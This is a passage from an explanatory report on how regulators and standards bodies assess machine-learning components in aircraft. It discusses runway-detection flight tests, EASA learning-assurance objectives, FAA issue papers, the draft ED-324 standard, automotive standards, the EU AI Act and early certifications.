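If the networks predict angles of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 degrees, each with a variance of 0.01, the total variance is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, which is a standard deviation of about 0.17 degrees. The 0.02 is the variance between the four predictions. If all four networks make the same mistake, it falls to zero and the system reports a wrong answer with high confidence. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that developers must justify that the networks have no common failure modes. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that networks trained from different seeds respond differently to unfamiliar images, so disagreement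 is a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the four networks share the gaps in their training data.

In March 2021, FAA staff were aboard two test flights in Florida. The table shows the 18 approaches, not counting each flight's final landing.

| Runway | Approaches in training data | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Good, with brief losses of the runway during sharp turns |
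| Vero Beach 12L | 0 | 4 | Good in two; no guidance in two, after the system detected several runways |
| Vero Beach 12R | 0 | 3 | Good despite sun glare, with a small error in distance and height |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance at dusk, starting closer to the runway as the light faded |

Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. A summary published by AVweb (2022) described its performance as robust and reported that it identified both runways it had been trained on and runways it had not. The detailed results are more mixed, because the system gave no guidance on two of seven approaches to unfamiliar runways. These failures were safe because the system detected that its estimates were very uncertain. Between airports, it also briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.

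The accounts of the evening flight are hard to reconcile. Balduzzi and colleagues write that the system always engaged more than one nautical mile from Sebastian, but also that FAA pilots reported seeing the runway in evening conditions when the system did not detect it. The pilots may have meant the final landing, when the system did not engage at all. That landing was in low light, well outside the operating limits.

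Even if the 18 approaches were a random sample and none produced dangerously wrong guidance, they would support only an upper bound of 15% on the failure rate. The measurements were also rough. On the first approach, the guidance mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track. The system measures sideways angles from a point two kilometres beyond the start of the runway, so 0.3 degrees is about 30 metres at the beginning of the guidance and 13 metres at the end. The team assumed GPS could be wrong by ten metres. The flights could therefore reveal large errors, but could not show that the system is accurate to within a few metres.

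The small error at Vero Beach came from a slightly wrong runway width in the database. If the database gives 30 metres for a runway that is 32 metres wide, the calculated distance and height are both about 6% too small. The approach angle is still correct because it depends on their ratio. Three redundant networks would not reveal this kind of error if they all used the same database.

The tested version also differed from the planned product. Its slower computer checked for runways only every 1.4 seconds, so the system lost them in sharp turns, and its input monitor was switched off because it was unfinished. The team's strongest claim is that its development process leads to performance guarantees. The monitor is meant to ensure that images meet the conditions under which those guarantees hold, so the flights did not test an essential part of the claim.

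### Arguments for other systems

Späth, Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, wrote Overarching Properties arguments for three publicly available applications and found that the strategies differed with the technology. Daw and Holloway, two of the co-authors, summarise the arguments. The argument for a camera-based landing system relies on the quality of the training data, performance measures and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The argument for a collision avoidance network can use formal verification and a safety net in operation, because the network imitates a validated table. The argument for an engine monitor, which combines learning with physical models, adds evidence from networks adapted from one task to another.

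The landing system has no table or physical model to fall back on, so representative data matter more for it than for the other two systems. A robustness score from either of those systems would be weak evidence about the landing system.

Späth and colleagues also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. For a landing system, one might be that the runways in the training data have fresher markings than those in service. Späth and colleagues argue that structured arguments let an authority compare how different applicants justify similar technologies. If the arguments include defeaters, the authority can ask each applicant about the same weakness.

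Luettig and colleagues compared this approach with EASA's guidance by applying both to ADIMA. They followed EASA's development process and met key objectives, but many other objectives did not apply because EASA had designed them around human users. The Overarching Properties helped them uncover several defeaters in the technology. Daw and Holloway add that the work revealed difficulties with verification coverage.

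ADIMA can control both cabin lighting, at Level D, and emergency lighting, at Level A. A shared error could disable all the emergency lights at once, so Luettig and colleagues require redundancy with dissimilar parts. Paul and colleagues set no such condition for the three runway networks, although cameras on the same aircraft are exposed to the same darkness, glare and rain.

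## What do regulators and standards accept?

As of early December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA has a general rule in force specifying which test results are enough to approve a learned component. EASA has published detailed objectives and is turning them into rules. The FAA decides with each applicant separately what evidence is needed, and the industry standard that both authorities might recognise is still a draft.

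### Learning assurance at EASA

EASA set out its expectations in the second issue of a concept paper (March 2024). The concept paper's central idea is learning assurance, which *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes as development assurance extended to data and training. The developer takes planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process, and shows that the component meets its requirements, generalises to new inputs and is robust. The table lists the objectives closest to robustness testing, with the evidence EASA expects to accept.

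| Objective | What the applicant must do | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07 | Verify the data | Counts of samples in each part of the ODD; statistical comparisons with the right distribution |
| LM-04 | Provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds" | A bound from learning theory or from a large separate test set |
| LM-09 | Evaluate the trained network on the test data | Measured performance, passed on to the safety assessment |
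| LM-11 | Analyse the stability of the learning algorithm | Effects of changed training data, wrong labels or different starting weights |
| LM-12 | Verify the trained network's stability throughout the ODD | Tests with disturbances such as sensor noise, including at edges, corners and singular points |
| LM-13 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Tests in snow or fog, with inputs from outside the ODD, and with adversarial inputs |

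LM-04 concerns the generalisation gap *G*, the difference between the error on the training data and the error in service. The applicant has to show that *G* is probably below some limit. One bound that EASA cites is

*G* < √{[*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)]/*n*},

where *n* is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns this type of network can fit. With 100,000 examples, a δ of 5% and a *d* of only 1,000, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data.

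In the meantime, EASA accepts bounds based on a separate test set. With 100,000 independent test images, a standard inequality limits the difference between the measured error and the true error to about 0.4 percentage points, however complex the network is. LM-04 then adds little to LM-09 except a statement of confidence. Under another objective, LM-14, the applicant has to verify the bound using the test data, which is circular if the bound came from the same data.

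EASA sets no pass mark for any of these tests. The applicant defines the acceptable levels and documents them before testing. In the dirty-lens example, the applicant would record a limit of one dangerous error in 1,000 landings. If the network then made two such errors in 1,000 landings, under LM-09 that figure would go back to the safety engineers, who would need a monitor that misses at most one dangerous error in 200, instead of one in 100.

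A single robustness score cannot satisfy LM-13, because the required test cases have different correct responses. If snow is within the ODD, the component has to find the runway in snow, but it should reject an image from outside the ODD. If testers find adversarial inputs, EASA suggests adding them to the training data to make the retrained network more robust. Those inputs then become development data, and EASA warns that going back to an earlier step may invalidate the test set.

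Several objectives address faults that an ordinary test score can hide. LM-11 covers the differences between training runs that D'Amour and colleagues found. IMP-08 to IMP-10 require the performance, stability and robustness tests to be repeated on the network in the form that will run on the aircraft. To confirm that testing is complete, the applicant must show that the performance evaluation covers all pairs of ODD parameters. Tests that meet this requirement can still miss a combination of three conditions that causes a collision, as the collision avoidance example showed.

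### How EASA treats representativeness

EASA calls complete and representative data a prerequisite for performance on unseen inputs. For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, the applicant can measure representativeness with goodness-of-fit tests. The applicant should choose the method before seeing the results, to avoid picking one that happens to pass. This safeguard is useful, but a small data set still passes such tests more easily than a large one.

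For images, EASA thinks that checking a few parameters may be too shallow. It suggests a program that estimates how likely a data set is to come from the intended distribution. The program must give a high probability to data from that distribution and a low probability to other data, so the developer needs examples of both. If those examples include no wet runways, there is no assurance that the program would detect that a data set lacks them. To assess whether the data are complete, EASA follows the MLEAP project and expects several methods and extensive expert judgement.

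EASA's definition is unclear because it asks for data sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" and independently. A uniform sample of lighting conditions might contain as many night images as day images, while a sample with the right distribution would match actual use. An applicant should state which kind of sample each result comes from.

EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for networks that imitate an accurate conventional model, since that model can supply all the test data.

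### How binding are EASA's objectives?

EASA states in the foreword to the concept paper that the objectives are not yet definitive or detailed guidance, and it does not promise approval to an applicant who follows them. EASA can give them force within a project by citing them in a certification review item, a document that records how one applicant will deal with a novel issue.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks that learn offline from labelled examples, and none at Level A or B. A developer cannot claim a lower level for a network merely because it is part of a larger system. The runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues analysed would therefore be ineligible, however good its test results were.

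EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, link this work to the EU AI Act. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, which EASA calls AI Levels 1 and 2. These levels describe the human's role and are unrelated to development assurance levels. Ryan (2026) reports that the public comment period closed in March 2026 and that commenters were still waiting for EASA's responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

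In June 2026 EASA also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and AI Level 3, or "advanced automation", where a human may be remote or absent. EASA accepted comments until 12 August and described this as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap (EASA, 2026).

In the meantime, according to the conference paper, EASA wants authorities to ask how the applicant selected and labelled the data, whether the data are representative, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. EASA also proposes that organisations need not qualify an AI tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output. On that principle, a developer who uses an AI system to label the runway images and checks only a sample of the labels would probably have to qualify the labelling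 system.

### Issue papers at the FAA

In 2024 the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance, which sets out a strategy but no detailed certification rules. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, applicants should use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and start with functions whose failure matters little. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before installation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. The first approvals will cover only learned AI.

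Where existing processes fall short, the FAA and the applicant agree on a means of compliance and record it in an issue paper. The agreement covers one project, so the next applicant cannot simply rely on it.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has described six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence:

- precision, or how closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data;
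- behaviour, both inside and outside the ODD;
- expected error in use;
- the statistical level of confidence in the output;
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input is disturbed;
- completeness, meaning that the data cover the range of valid inputs.

Robustness comes under two of these headings: sensitivity, which corresponds to stability under small changes, and behaviour outside the ODD, which includes the response to off-nominal inputs. Representativeness is not on the list, but the expected error depends on it, as the night-landing example showed. An applicant who showed only that the data were complete therefore could not justify a figure for the expected error.

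The best-documented case is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial, since the pilot decides whether to follow the advice and the function is at Level D. The company described the network, its ODD, its data collection and training, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can show compliance.

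In *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025), a report on an industry panel, Kyle Ford of Collins says that the work with the FAA took over a year and was meant to test the certification path. The case is a good test of the procedure but a weak precedent for camera-based systems. The older algorithm can presumably calculate the right altitude for any input, so the developer can check the network against it, but no such algorithm exists for finding a runway in an image.

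### The joint standard

ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. Its working group includes companies, universities and authorities. SAE International and EUROCAE presented the seventh draft to the FAA in August 2025 (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, up to Level C. Developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for Level A or B, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the group has not agreed on guidance for those levels.

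The draft covers data quality criteria, collection, preparation and the division into training, validation and test sets. The developer must verify that the data sets, the descriptions of the data processing and the trained network all meet their requirements. The developer therefore specifies how representative the data must be and then verifies it, and the August presentation gives no numerical threshold. The developer must also show that the network performs the same in the larger system or software as it did after training, because tests of separate items cannot establish this.

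According to the presentation, a deployed network is software and is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, yet safety in machine learning amounts to performance at thresholds and acceptance of some error. These statements are compatible only if "correct" means that the error rate is within its limit. A network that misses one runway in 1,000 would then be correct if its requirements allow that. This is a weaker standard than the Overarching Properties, which require the network to do what it should under all foreseeable conditions.

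Publication of ED-324 has slipped. A ballot that ended in April 2025 produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more from August to mid-September. At the time, the working group planned to publish in June 2026, but its page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first users may have to interpret the objectives without official examples.

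After the standard is published, EASA and the FAA would each still have to recognise it as an accepted way to comply, as both did with DO-178C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was worried the standard would come too late for its rulemaking, while the FAA objected that it concentrates on the development process and too little on the finished network.

### Standards first or applications first?

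Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach as standards-first and the American one as applications-first. EASA wants terminology, policy and objectives in place before it approves the first systems. It reasons that learning disrupts the methods that certification relies on, so assurance has to move to the learning process itself. Published objectives also let applicants see what to expect before they spend money on data. The FAA would rather learn from concrete projects and write general standards later.

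The former FAA engineer Wes Ryan defended the American approach on the panel that Evans reports, contrasting it with an attempt "to regulate every possibility up front". Ford argued that engineers verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever technology is inside. He added that a trained network is frozen and always gives the same output for the same input. This makes a test repeatable but does not show how the network will behave on untested inputs. Ford's first point also omits that reviewers of conventional software can read the code as well as test it.

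Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air taxi company Joby Aviation was more demanding about data. He said developers must prove that their training data fully represent the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will encounter, and called this hard but manageable "with rigor and documentation". Documentation can show where the images came from, but proving that they are representative also requires comparing them with the conditions in service.

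If authorities write objectives before they have seen many applications, they may ask for something that nobody can supply, and the theoretical bounds in LM-04 come close to this. But if they start with easy applications, they learn little about the hard ones. For example, an applicant cannot work out how many fog images a landing system needs from experience with a cruise-altitude adviser at Level D.

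EASA's and the FAA's approaches are more alike in practice than their labels suggest. EASA already handles early applications through project documents much like the FAA's issue papers, and the FAA's roadmap relies on industry standards. The main risk for manufacturers is having to certify the same network twice with different evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore recommend joint pilot projects and mutual recognition of findings. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two authorities agreed in June 2026 to hold regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation.

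### Cars, spacecraft and the EU AI Act

Road vehicle standards put more weight on unlisted conditions than the Overarching Properties do, which require a record of "all known" conditions. ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as a camera system missing a pedestrian in low sun. Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They must then reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

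ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to make an assurance argument, set requirements for their data sets and check that the data meet them. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers autonomous products and requires a safety case. It does not prescribe a test score or a number of test miles, so the developer has to argue that the chosen tests represent road conditions. All three are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

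The European space standards body published a machine learning handbook in 2024. Its handbooks give advice and contain no requirements, so a customer who wants evidence of representative data has to ask for it in the contract.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum. Article 10 requires data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these requirements would have applied from August 2026 to listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The European Commission (2025) proposed simplifying the Act and postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The proposal needed approval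 from the European Parliament and the Council.

These dates do not directly affect aircraft or cars, because the Act leaves both to their own safety laws. Article 108 requires future aviation rules to take the Act's requirements into account. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as its response, so an aircraft maker will meet Article 15 mainly through EASA's rules.

| Document | Force in late 2026 | How the developer must support representativeness |
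|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Guidance; EASA can apply it to a project | Measure it, with goodness-of-fit tests for simple parameters and methods for high-dimensional data for images |
| FAA issue paper | Applies to one project | As agreed; the FAA expects evidence of completeness |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Verify the data against written requirements |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Argue it as part of the case that the remaining risk is acceptable |
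| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Argue it, supported by checks of the data |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Argue it in the safety case |
| Space handbook | Advice | As the contract requires |
| EU AI Act | Law; reaches aircraft through EASA's rules | Ensure it and document it |

### What have authorities approved?

The clearest approval so far is for a runway overrun warning system from Brazil's Embraer. Brazil's aviation authority announced a special condition for AI in aircraft, including neural networks, when it approved the system (Anac, 2025). A special condition is an extra requirement for a design feature that existing rules do not cover. EASA approved the system for Embraer's E-Jet E2 airliners in July 2026, according to *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié…* (Le Journal de l'Aviation, 2026).

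During the final approach, the system repeatedly calculates whether the remaining runway is long enough, based on the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking capability, and the state of the runway. If it is not, the system warns the crew, who decide whether to abandon the landing. Le Journal de l'Aviation mentions neither machine learning nor the development assurance level. An applicant citing the approval as a precedent would need to know which part of the system is learned, the assurance level of that part, and which tests the authorities accepted. The system described also takes a few physical quantities as inputs, and their ranges and combinations are much easier to check than those of images.

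The Collins altitude adviser has an agreed means of compliance at Level D, but this does not show that the finished product has been installed and approved. Vision systems have taken longer than their developers hoped. Daedalean planned to certify a camera-based traffic detector at Level C in 2023, after the FAA had written an issue paper for it and EASA a certification review item. But Bezzecchi and colleagues later wrote that EASA's first formal approvals of AI systems were expected by the end of 2025, so EASA cannot have approved the detector in 2023. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, also expected runway overrun warnings to be approved before traffic detection.
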